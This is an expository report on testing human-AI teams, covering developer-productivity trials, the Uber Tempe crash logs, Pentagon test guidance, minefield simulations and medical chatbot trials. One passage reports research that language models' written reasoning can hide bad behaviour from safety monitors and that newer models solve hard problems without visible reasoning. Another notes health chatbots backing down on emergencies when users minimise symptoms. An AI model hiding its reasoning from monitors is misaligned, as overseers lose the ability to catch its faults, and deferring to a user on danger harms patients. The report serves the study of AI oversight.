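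The distance between the paddles is also closely tied to the task, since spreading out helps them hit more balls. A pilot's gaze is much less directly connected to winning a dogfight. The researchers measured movement and performance in the same games, so they found an association within the test but did not show that movement predicts performance under new conditions. They could check this with their existing data by using movement in the easier games to predict scores in the hardest ones.

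The machine partners played at roughly human level but could not adapt to their teammates. Movement and performance might be related differently with a machine that could adapt, so testers would need to repeat the analysis for each new kind of partner.

### Disturbing a team and timing its recovery

Gorman and colleagues, whose method came up earlier as a model for testing nurses, measure coordination by disrupting it. A pilot, a navigator and a photographer operate a simulated remotely piloted aircraft together, and during a mission the testers introduce a fault, such as a failed display. The testers record the crew's messages, the control inputs and the state of the aircraft, and try to identify when each changes and when it settles again.

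Testers can detect such a change by calculating entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a series of events is. If p is the share of events of each kind, entropy is −Σ p log₂ p. Suppose a crew sends four kinds of message. Normally one kind makes up 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, which gives an entropy of 1.36 bits. After a fault all four become equally common, and the entropy rises to 2 bits. Testers can repeat the calculation over a moving time window to see how quickly the crew reacts and how long it takes to return to its usual pattern.

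This gives testers a graded result even when every mission succeeds. Twenty crews might all complete the mission despite the fault, but some might recover in 30 seconds and others in eight minutes. A second fault after three minutes would probably be much more dangerous for the slower crews.

But returning to its usual communication pattern doesn't always mean a crew has recovered. A crew that ignores the fault may never leave its usual pattern, while a good crew may adopt a new one and keep it for the rest of the mission. Testers therefore need to measure the crew's performance as well as its communication. They also need to use several different faults, because a crew that has just dealt with a failed display will be ready for another.

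### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Asking people whether a machine helps them is much cheaper than tracking their eyes or staging failures, but their answers can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) showed this in a trial for METR, which evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose on which tasks they could use AI.

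The programmers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed AI had saved them 20 per cent.

The programmers also reported their own working times, so the trial does not show that all self-report is unreliable. They could record how long a task took, but they misjudged how long it would have taken without AI. Pilots make the same kind of comparison when they say that an AI improves their performance. Their ratings of effort or frustration are easier to give accurately because they describe an experience the pilots have just had, but those ratings cannot show whether the AI helped.

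The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, and METR's later results suggest a speedup. METR (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones.

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning programmers, later trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
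| New programmers, later trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR believes the true gains were probably larger than the later figures suggest. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent said they had withheld some tasks for that reason. For example, if AI halves the time for four of ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other six, the true saving is 20 per cent. If the programmer withholds two of those four tasks, the measured saving falls to 12.5 per cent.

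Self-reports have become much more optimistic. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI had tripled their speed. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. The researchers could inspect the public work of two of the seven people who claimed the largest gains, and concluded that both had overstated how much AI had increased its value.

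METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a design that avoids the problem of withheld tasks. Each participant had eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster, using one of two randomly assigned AI models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This preliminary study compares only the two models, so it does not show how much either helps compared with working without AI. Flight testers could compare two versions of an AI agent the same way, by randomly assigning each pilot to one version and giving all pilots the same scenarios and second task.

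## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, and what recorded internal states revealed

Sensors on a pilot record only the human part of a human-machine team. When the machine makes a bad decision, testers also need a record of what it detected and how it chose its action. A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much such a record can add. On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

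Three months later, researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) used the crash as an example in a paper on testing autonomous systems. Federal investigators had not finished, so the researchers could only list possible explanations. The final accident report, from November 2019, makes it possible to check that list against the car's records.

### Perceiving, reasoning and selecting

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argue in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that mission results cannot establish that a complex autonomous system is dependable. Its inputs, memory contents and possible actions combine in too many ways to test, and nobody knows how often each combination will occur in use, so testers can't draw a representative sample. Black-box tests, which examine only inputs and outputs, have the same weakness. The researchers therefore want testers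 to record how both the person and the machine reach their decisions.

They divide a decision into three stages. Perception turns sensor signals into objects, such as a dog 12 metres away. Reasoning works out what follows, such as where the dog will be in two seconds. Selection picks an action, such as braking. An error at any stage can lead to the same bad outcome.

Their main example is an operator who watches a radar display while software draws attention to possible targets. If the operator keeps missing a certain type of threat, there are at least five possible reasons:

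- The radar does not detect the threat.
- The software classifies it wrongly.
- The software classifies it correctly but treats it as not worth a cue.
- The software gives a cue, but in an unsuitable form.
- The operator overlooks a suitable cue.

The count of missed threats is the same in all five cases, and several of the reasons may apply at once. Retraining the operator would not fix a radar that returns no signal. To find the reason, testers need to know whether the radar picked up the threat, how the software labelled it, whether a cue appeared and whether the operator looked at it.

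Diagnosis can also show whether a repair is possible. The radar in the example detects movement, so it should easily pick out a fast target. If it doesn't, engineers can probably fix the fault without making anything else worse. Slow targets are harder to detect because wind can cause false alarms. Raising the detection threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real targets, the same trade-off as in setting a baggage screener's cut-off. A stationary target may look exactly like its background, in which case there may be no design that can detect it. Sparrow and colleagues point out that for many autonomous systems, no theory predicts which problems are easy or hard.

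### Four possible explanations for the crash

Early news reports suggested that Uber's car had detected the woman but taken no action to avoid her. Sparrow and colleagues offered four explanations, which they described as speculative:

- The system mistook her for something harmless, such as a plastic bag.
- It misjudged where she was in relation to the road.
- It predicted that she would be out of the way before the car arrived.
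- It recognised the danger but left the response to the operator, because such warnings were so often false.

The first two are perception errors, and the third is a reasoning error. In the fourth, the machine may have worked as its designers intended, and the fault would be in how they divided the work between the machine and the person.

### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's logs and from video of the cabin. Uber's system combined radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. As the car approached at about 44 mph, the system recorded the following:

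| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
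| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The system never classified the woman walking across the road as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and tracked her as a new object. Without those positions it could not tell how she was moving, so it usually treated her as stationary. When it labeled her a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to build up a new history, it assumed she would travel along her lane. Its designers had also not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

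The system planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds it no longer could. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system alerted the operator only when the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. Even then the system did not brake hard, because it was designed to do so only if that would prevent the collision altogether, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

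Removing the delay alone would have made little difference, because the system also limited how quickly braking could build up. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before impact. Immediate braking at the system's limit of 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 17 mph. But the build-up limit was 5 m/s³, so reaching full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds, and the car would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph. Uber later removed the delay and raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³, which by the same rough calculation would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

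The logs support three of the four explanations, at least in part. The system misidentified the woman, though not as something like a plastic bag. It also predicted her path wrongly, though the prediction was that she would stay still or follow the lane, not that she would get out of the way. In the last 1.2 seconds, it detected the danger but left the response to the operator because its developers were concerned about false alarms. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the system misjudged her location, and the investigators used its position data to reconstruct her path.

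### What the operator was doing

The cabin camera recorded the operator looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Her final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted about five. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

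The operator told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the car's tablet, which showed the route and let her record unusual events. The tablet's log contained no interaction at that time, and a video service's records showed that her account had streamed a television programme throughout the trip. The camera could not see her phone, so its footage alone did not establish what she was looking at. The investigators needed the tablet log, the streaming records and the footage to reject her explanation.

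A recording can also mislead. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much better than the video from the car's forward-facing cameras suggests. In the video, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, which might suggest that even an attentive driver would have seen her too late. In a police re-enactment, an officer driving towards the site at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (about 194 metres). The officer was moving slowly and knew what to look for, so this distance overstates how far away a driver would notice someone in ordinary driving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

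### Different faults and different repairs

The crash killed one person, on a route that Uber's test cars had driven about 50,000 times. Uber could not have learned what to change from those numbers alone. The logs and video pointed to faults in five places, and Uber made changes in each.

| Place | Fault | Change after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The classification kept changing and was never "pedestrian" | New way of combining data from the sensors |
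| Prediction | The system discarded earlier positions and did not expect people to cross there | It keeps earlier positions and allows for such crossings |
| Selection | It delayed braking and would not brake hard just to soften an impact | It brakes hard without a delay, even if it cannot prevent the collision |
| Person | The operator was looking down | A camera system sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor |
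| Division of work | One person had to catch the system's errors, without a timely alert | A second person rides in the car, and Volvo's emergency braking stays on |

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and found that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision had contributed. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, after installing the tablets to make recording events easier. Uber had cameras in its cars but rarely reviewed the video. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the system driving and had received a performance award, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked her footage.

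Uber also lacked effective protection against automation complacency, the tendency to pay too little attention to a machine that seems to work well. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures when a system rarely fails. Improving the software could therefore make operators less attentive, so replacing one careless operator would not have solved the problem.

Two simulations tested some of the repairs. In one, Volvo tested the emergency braking it had built into the car, which Uber had disabled while its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The braking prevented the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been worse.

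Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. The new version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Uber's engineers already knew about the case when they changed the software, which weakens this result as evidence. The simulation also tested several changes together, so it does not show which one prevented the crash. Uber could have found out by adding the changes one at a time and using a range of new crossings, as Volvo did.

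### The Pentagon's guidance on instrumentation

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) cites the IDA paper and adopts its argument. According to the guidebook, testers who want to extrapolate to other conditions must assess both whether the outcomes are acceptable and whether the system makes decisions for the right reasons. The automated car that stays on the road by detecting kerbs, and would drive off a cliff, achieves good outcomes for the wrong reason.

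Developers often remove diagnostic tools before they deliver a system. The department suggests keeping them, much as airliners carry flight recorders, because each retraining can change a model's performance unpredictably. The tools add weight and use space and power, and developers may regard the data as their property, so the department advises buyers to secure access in the contract. Where people work closely with the machine, the contract may also need to cover measurements of the people, especially under stress or heavy workload.

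In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense calls recording a machine's decisions "cognitive instrumentation". Testers log the sensor readings, the system's internal representation of its surroundings and the path to each decision, then vary the conditions and see how these records change. With Uber's car, they could have moved a dummy with a bicycle across a closed road at different speeds and checked how long each classification lasted. This might have exposed the problem with discarded positions before anyone was hurt.

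The department also lists drawbacks to cognitive instrumentation. It is expensive, makes testing more complex and can produce more data than testers can handle. It may still not make an AI component understandable, and resources for the method are lacking, according to the guidebook.

### Machines without readable steps

Investigators could read the log of Uber's car because its engineers had divided the system into stages and given objects names such as "vehicle" and "bicycle". Sparrow and colleagues acknowledge that some AI systems, and often people, don't cleanly separate perception, reasoning and selection. A neural network trained end to end, for example, may turn camera images directly into steering and braking. Testers can record every number inside such a network without finding one that means "bicycle".

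They can still learn something by changing the input. If they erase the bicycle from a recorded image and the network brakes earlier, the bicycle was affecting its decision. LIME, a method in the AI guidebook, makes many slightly altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the network's outputs for those copies. This model estimates which features mattered for that input, but it may be wrong about a different scene.

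Testers can also train a small model, called a probe, to predict from the network's internal values whether a pedestrian is present. If the probe succeeds, the network contains that information. The probe's success does not prove that the information affects whether the car brakes.

The reasoning that many language models write out is itself an output and may not describe how the model reached its answer, so these models may be harder to inspect than they seem. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that safety monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to a problem. The log from Uber's car was stronger evidence of how the system reached its decisions, because it recorded the classifications and predicted paths that the system used to plan the car's movements.

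Written reasoning may also leave out more of the work as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as one part of a wider weakening of the properties that let people monitor AI systems. According to a Chinese news report on the institute's mathematics tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models could only do this with problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes.

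These results come from language models, so they are little evidence about the software in a car. They matter for teams in which a person takes advice from a language model. If such a model gives bad advice without writing out its reasoning, testers may not be able to tell whether it misread the facts or drew the wrong conclusion from them.

### How often the same faults occur

Even a complete and accurate log of one crash does not show how often the same faults occur. The 50,000 earlier trips are of limited help, because the system can fail in this way only when someone crosses in front of the car. Similarly, a baggage screener can miss a dangerous item only when a bag contains one.

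Logs and video from uneventful trips would be more useful. Suppose the software mishandled a crossing pedestrian once in 10,000 trips, and operators were looking away at the critical moment 34 per cent of the time. Both would happen together about once in 29,000 trips. A second operator who looked away just as often, but independently, would reduce this to about once in 87,000. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, since two people in a car may distract each other or each assume that the other is watching.

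The rate of one in 10,000 is invented, and the 34 per cent comes from one operator on the night of the crash. Uber could have estimated both rates beforehand by counting how often its software changed its classification of a crossing pedestrian and by reviewing a random sample of cabin video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Its checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation, so that number does not show how common violations were.

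## Simulated people in team tests, from a bomb-clearing simulation to a medical chatbot trial

Volvo could test its braking on 20 versions of the Tempe crash because the pedestrian was simulated. Testers can also simulate the people in a human-machine team. Simulated operators can repeat a task thousands of times under any conditions the testers choose, while a volunteer working full time would need about 15 years to complete 30,000 one-hour missions.

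Tests with simulated people are useful only if those people behave enough like real ones. Researchers at George Washington University have used simulated operators to compare ways of combining people with AI. In a trial at Oxford, simulated users of medical chatbots were a poor guide to real users.

### Crossing a simulated minefield

In the George Washington simulation, an uncrewed ground vehicle crosses a map with hidden explosives. A drone scans the road ahead, and a person or an AI judges whether the road is clear. If it seems unsafe, a person or an AI picks another road. The researchers record how long the crossing takes and how many explosives the vehicle hits. A hit delays the vehicle but doesn't destroy it.

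Singh and Szajnfarber's *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting* describes an early version of the simulation in which the AI needed one minute to judge a road and a person needed 30. The AI alone averaged 76 minutes per crossing and 0.26 mines hit. People alone took 212 minutes and hit none. A combination of the two took 102 minutes and also hit none, so teamwork looked like an easy choice.

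Later versions gave less clear-cut results. A 2026 article by the same researchers in *INSIGHT*, the magazine of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), compares seven ways of judging the road.

| Arrangement | Who judges whether the road is clear |
|---|---|
| Human only | The person |
| AI only | The AI |
| Human-AI team | The person on grassy or rocky ground, the AI on swampy, sandy or wooded ground |
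| Human approver | The AI, but the person redoes the judgement if the AI's confidence is too low |
| Human along the loop | The AI, which asks the person when its own confidence is low |
| AI along the loop | The person, who asks the AI when their own confidence is low |
| AI on the loop | Both, and the AI wins a disagreement only if it is clearly more confident |

The researchers combined each of these with three ways of choosing an alternative road, for a total of 21 arrangements. The AI chooses, the person chooses, or the AI chooses while the person switches it between cautious and bold modes.

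### Rules for trust and fatigue

*A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) uses a simulated human approver who accepts the AI's judgement only if the AI's confidence reaches a threshold, which represents the person's trust. The threshold falls after each correct AI decision and rises by 20 per cent after the vehicle hits an explosive.

Suppose the threshold starts at 70 per cent and falls by half a percentage point after each correct decision. After 20 correct decisions it is 60 per cent. Hitting an explosive raises it by a fifth, to 72 per cent, and the AI then needs 24 more correct decisions to bring it back to 60. People plausibly lose trust faster than they gain it, but the presentation gives no measurements of real operators to support the size of either change.

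The 2026 version adds fatigue. Each decision lowers the bottom of the person's accuracy range by 0.3 percentage points and the top by 0.2, up to a limit. The midpoint falls by 0.25 points per decision, so an operator who starts better than the AI eventually loses the advantage.

| Terrain | Person's accuracy at the start | AI's accuracy | Decisions until the midpoints are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
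| Rocky | 70–85% | 55–75% | 50 |
| Grassy | 75–85% | 65–75% | 40 |
| Wooded | 65–75% | 55–75% | 20 |
| Swampy | 65–70% | 60–70% | 10 |
| Sandy | 70–80% | 80–85% | AI better from the start |

The researchers chose these ranges to represent an AI that is excellent in narrow circumstances but unreliable when those circumstances change, and a person who is more consistent but gets tired.

### What happened on larger maps and new terrain

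In the 2025 results, changing only how the person and the AI worked together significantly changed the outcomes, although the AI's technical performance stayed the same. Some combinations scored outside the range between the person alone and the AI alone. Enlarging the map while keeping the density of explosives the same greatly changed how some arrangements compared with others.

The INCOSE article describes this effect for six map sizes, from 5 × 5 to 15 × 15 points, with explosives on a quarter of the roads. On small maps, all the arrangements hit similar numbers of explosives. On larger maps, the human-only and human-approver arrangements became riskier, while the risk with the AI-only arrangement remained steady. The team that divided the work by terrain also coped well, probably because the AI handled three of the five terrains and left the person with fewer decisions.

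Fatigue adds to the danger. If a quarter of the roads have explosives and a person judges 75 per cent of roads correctly, 10 per cent of the roads they call clear have explosives. After 40 decisions their accuracy falls to 65 per cent, and that share rises to 15 per cent.

The researchers also replaced the mixed map with maps of a single terrain. The human-only and AI-along-the-loop arrangements changed least, and the human-approver and human-along-the-loop arrangements changed most. Of the 210 possible pairs of arrangements, 77 per cent contained two arrangements whose crossing times were affected differently by the switch to sandy ground, compared with 25 per cent for wooded ground. The best arrangement on one terrain was not always the best on another.

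These differences were statistically significant, but that means less in a simulation than in an experiment with people, because researchers can make almost any difference significant by simulating more missions. Singh and Szajnfarber sensibly also required a minimum effect size. However, more runs cannot show whether real operators tire at the assumed rate.

The result for large maps depends heavily on that assumption, because longer routes need more decisions and each decision makes the person less accurate. If the simulated person had improved with practice instead, larger maps might have favoured the human-only arrangement. The simulation is more useful for learning which combinations protect the team from a tired operator, because that is hard to work out from the rule alone.

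Other assumptions probably make the teams look better than they would be in practice. The simulated person is always available and never slows down, and both partners' confidence exactly matches their accuracy. In reality, a person may not be free when many machines need help at once. The researchers mention a power cut in San Francisco that stalled many Waymo cars at the same time, and Waymo has fewer remote staff than vehicles.

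### People with and without a medical chatbot

The Oxford researchers used real people. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

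Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a student with a sudden, severe headache. They chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. A list of conditions counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots.

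| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People without a chatbot | At most about 48% | Not significantly different from people with a chatbot |

The figure of 48 per cent follows from the reported odds of naming a relevant condition, which were 1.76 times as high for people using their usual sources as for people using a chatbot, even though the chatbots did very well alone. Across all groups, people chose the right level of care 43 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

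A component test would have overestimated the chatbots and ranked them wrongly. When tested without people, Llama 3 was the best of the three at naming conditions, at 99.2 per cent, and Command R+ was the worst, at 90.8 per cent. But in conversations with people, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often.

### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues recorded every conversation, so they could see where the losses occurred. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, about 69 per cent on average. The success rate therefore fell by roughly 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the person's final answer.

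The first loss came partly from users leaving out information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the symptoms of gallstones did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in similar terms, and the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, though Bean and colleagues treat the difference in advice as inconsistency in the model. A doctor would probably have asked both people whether the headache was sudden.

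The second loss came when people chose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were relevant. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39 per cent were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than random picking would have. Their shorter final lists also had fewer chances to include a relevant condition, which accounts for some of the loss.

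A chatbot that asks better questions might prevent the first of these losses, and one that explains which condition fits best, and why, might reduce the second.

### Simulated patients who did too well

The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they told to act as a patient without medical knowledge and to consult each chatbot about the same scenarios. They ran every combination of scenario and chatbot ten times, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time and chose the right level of care 57 per cent of the time, doing much better than the real participants on both measures.

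Simulated patients could still be useful if they struggled with the same scenarios as real people. To check this, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicted real scores from simulated ones. A slope of 1 would mean that if simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real people did too. For the level of care, the slopes were 0.20 to 0.33, depending on the chatbot. For naming conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores gave no useful information about which scenarios people would find hard.

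The simulated patients also varied far too little, and running the same one again does not show how people differ. In 26 of the 30 combinations, they chose the right level of care either all ten times or never. If all ten repetitions always agree, the correlation between them is 1 and the design effect is 10, so ten trials give only as much information as one.

This lack of variety also affects the slopes for the level of care. Simulated scores of 0 and 100 per cent exaggerate the differences between scenarios, which flattens the line even if the easier scenarios are easier for everyone. The near-zero slopes for naming conditions are stronger evidence against these simulated patients. But they all used the same model and prompt, so the result does not rule out better simulations.

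### Models from 2024 and the trials that followed

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Current models are much stronger and may be better at drawing information out of people. But the 2024 models already named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time when given the full scenario, so better medical knowledge could close little of the gap in naming conditions. Most of any improvement would have to come from better conversations.

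Later studies address parts of this problem. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) assessed how well the chatbots communicated in conversations from the Oxford trial, so it covers the same three models. *SymptomAI* (2026) describes a much larger trial that randomly assigned 13,917 people in the United States to five kinds of chatbot conversation. Its researchers expected that a chatbot told to ask follow-up questions would list possible diagnoses more accurately than one that let the user lead. That addresses the first loss in the Oxford conversations. Neither study uses newer models to repeat the Oxford comparison of people with and without a chatbot.

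The Oxford participants were also role-playing. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a written scenario contains and has a stronger reason to get the answer right, but may be frightened or in pain.

### Why simulated users are too easy to help

Developers train language models to be helpful and knowledgeable, so the models are an odd choice to play a confused customer or patient. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) points out that simulated users tend to know too much and vary less than real people do.

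Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared real and simulated users in customer service. They asked 451 people to role-play customers in 165 tasks, such as booking a flight, and had 31 language models play the same customers with the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 64 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 78 per cent with language models, which gave more information at once and complained less when something went wrong.

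To compare how often people and a model do something, the researchers used this score:

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

M is the rate for the model and H the rate for people, and a perfect match scores 100. For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49 per cent of its messages and people in 15.3 per cent, which gives a score of about 48. Only 1 per cent of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's, which gives a score of about 7. These scores compare only averages, so a model whose simulated customers were all equally polite could score 100 even though real customers differ widely.

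The researchers combined scores for behaviour, task success and ratings of the agent into an index from 0 to 100. The best model scored 76, while different groups of people scored about 93 when compared with one another. Four models built to imitate people did no better. A prompt based on the study's findings made one model more human in some respects, but lowered its overall index from 71 to 65.

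A simulated customer can predict how often the agent succeeds without sounding human. GPT-4o had one of the lower scores for style, yet on groups of tasks of similar difficulty, the agent's success rates with GPT-4o differed from its rates with people by less than 10 percentage points on average. The rates for different groups of people differed from one another by about 8 points. Averages over groups of tasks can hide large errors on single tasks.

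Judging realism is therefore a poor substitute for checking predictions. In *SimAI* (2026), 30 mental health professionals and trainees interviewed simulated patients for 15 minutes each and rated how realistic they were. Such ratings suit a tool for training therapists, who need believable patients to practise on, but they would not show whether a simulated patient predicts how well real patients do with a chatbot. *Sim4IA-Bench* (2025) likewise argues that what a simulated user must get right depends on its purpose.

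### Fitting a simulated operator to real ones

Testers could make a simulated person more trustworthy by first adjusting its behaviour to match that of real people in conditions they have already tested. They would then use it to predict what people will do in new conditions, and record the prediction before running the test.

For the minefield, volunteers could cross small maps with the AI's help. The testers would measure how quickly their accuracy fell, and how their acceptance of the AI's judgements changed after correct decisions and after explosions. They would put those rates into the simulation, predict how many explosives new volunteers would hit on a larger map, and compare the prediction with the actual number. The prediction should also be more accurate than a simple guess, such as the same number of hits per road as on the small maps.

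The first step needs sessions long enough for a fall in accuracy to be detectable. Suppose people start at about 75 per cent accuracy and lose a quarter of a point with each decision, as in the simulation. If each volunteer made 20 decisions, average accuracy would be only 2.5 points lower in the last ten than in the first ten, and it would take about 470 volunteers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 60 decisions each, the difference between the two halves would be 7.5 points, and about 18 volunteers would give the same chance. These figures assume that everyone tires at the same rate, so a real test would need more volunteers.

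Several studies cover parts of this procedure. *Sim4IA-Bench* tests whether simulated users can predict a real person's next search query or remark. This checks the simulation against real behaviour, but it is a much smaller test than predicting how a team performs. Mai, Julius and Mishra (2025) propose comparing programmed human behaviour, based on models from cognitive science, with that of real participants in tasks where people and machines avoid obstacles together. Zhou and colleagues recommend improving a simulated user with one set of human conversations and evaluating it with different people and tasks, but they leave this to future work.

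*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) raises the possibility that testers would reach different conclusions about the same assistant if they trained simulated users on different collections of conversations. To check for this, testers could fit the simulated person to two separate collections and see whether the prediction changes.

### Using simulation to choose what to test with people

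Simulated people that haven't been fitted this carefully can still help testers find problems. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) simulated users of three health chatbots in India, South Africa and Kenya. They based the users on real conversations and made some play down their symptoms, because simulated users are otherwise too cooperative. The chatbots recognised emergencies at first but backed down when the user minimised them. For example, one agreed that a baby moving less at 32 weeks of pregnancy could be normal.

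A clinician can read that conversation and see that the advice is dangerous, whether or not the simulated user was typical. The test does not measure how often real users would receive such advice, and a test without failures would be weak evidence that the chatbots were safe. The lead researchers work for UserTrace, the company behind the simulation method, so they have an interest in showing that the method finds problems, but the failures are specific enough for others to check.

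Singh's dissertation, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, similarly presents the minefield simulation as a tool for deciding which arrangements are worth testing with people. Singh also found that some arrangements were sensitive to changes in trust. Those would be good candidates for early tests because their results depend most on a rule the researchers had to assume.

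Even a mediocre simulation can save many trials. Suppose a team performs badly in 20 of 1,000 operating conditions, and a simulation marks 100 conditions as risky, including 12 of the 20. If testers try 50 of the marked conditions with people, they can expect to find six of the bad ones. If they chose 50 of the 1,000 at random, they would find about one. But a simulation that predicted people's performance as poorly as the simulated Oxford patients did on naming medical conditions might mark only two of the 20, which is no better than chance.

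Even in the better case, eight of the 900 conditions that the simulation marked as safe are bad. Testers should therefore keep some trials for those 900, perhaps chosen with a pairwise design. Zhou and colleagues suggest a similar split for testing AI agents, with simulated users for broad comparisons and real people for a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. Testers can then report whether the agents rank the same with real people.

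## The Pentagon's 2024 test manual and the measurements it requires

The US Department of Defense expects its testers to combine several methods from the earlier cases. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of systems that contain AI, requires measurements of the operators, simulated missions and data on how the machine turns what it senses into action. The manual took effect on 9 December 2024, and less than six months later the defence secretary ordered deep cuts to the office that wrote it.

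### Who tests weapons, and when

Developmental testing, done while engineers are still working on a system, checks whether the design meets its technical specification. Operational testing shows whether military users can carry out a mission with the system. A drone's camera may meet its specification for sharpness and still fail an operational test because tired soldiers misread the display.

Military operational test agencies plan and run these tests. A small Pentagon office, led by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, writes the rules and reviews the tests of programmes on its oversight list. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. Because the director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress, the office has some independence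 from the people who want a weapon approved.

### What the manual requires testers to learn about operators

The manual counts the operator as part of the system under test, so its provisions apply to the joint system. The left column of this table lists some of these provisions. The manual does not specify how to measure them, so the right column gives methods like those in the earlier cases.

| What testers must evaluate | A possible measurement |
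|---|---|
| Whether users can predict the system's actions | Pause a mission, ask what the system will do next, and compare the answer with what it does |
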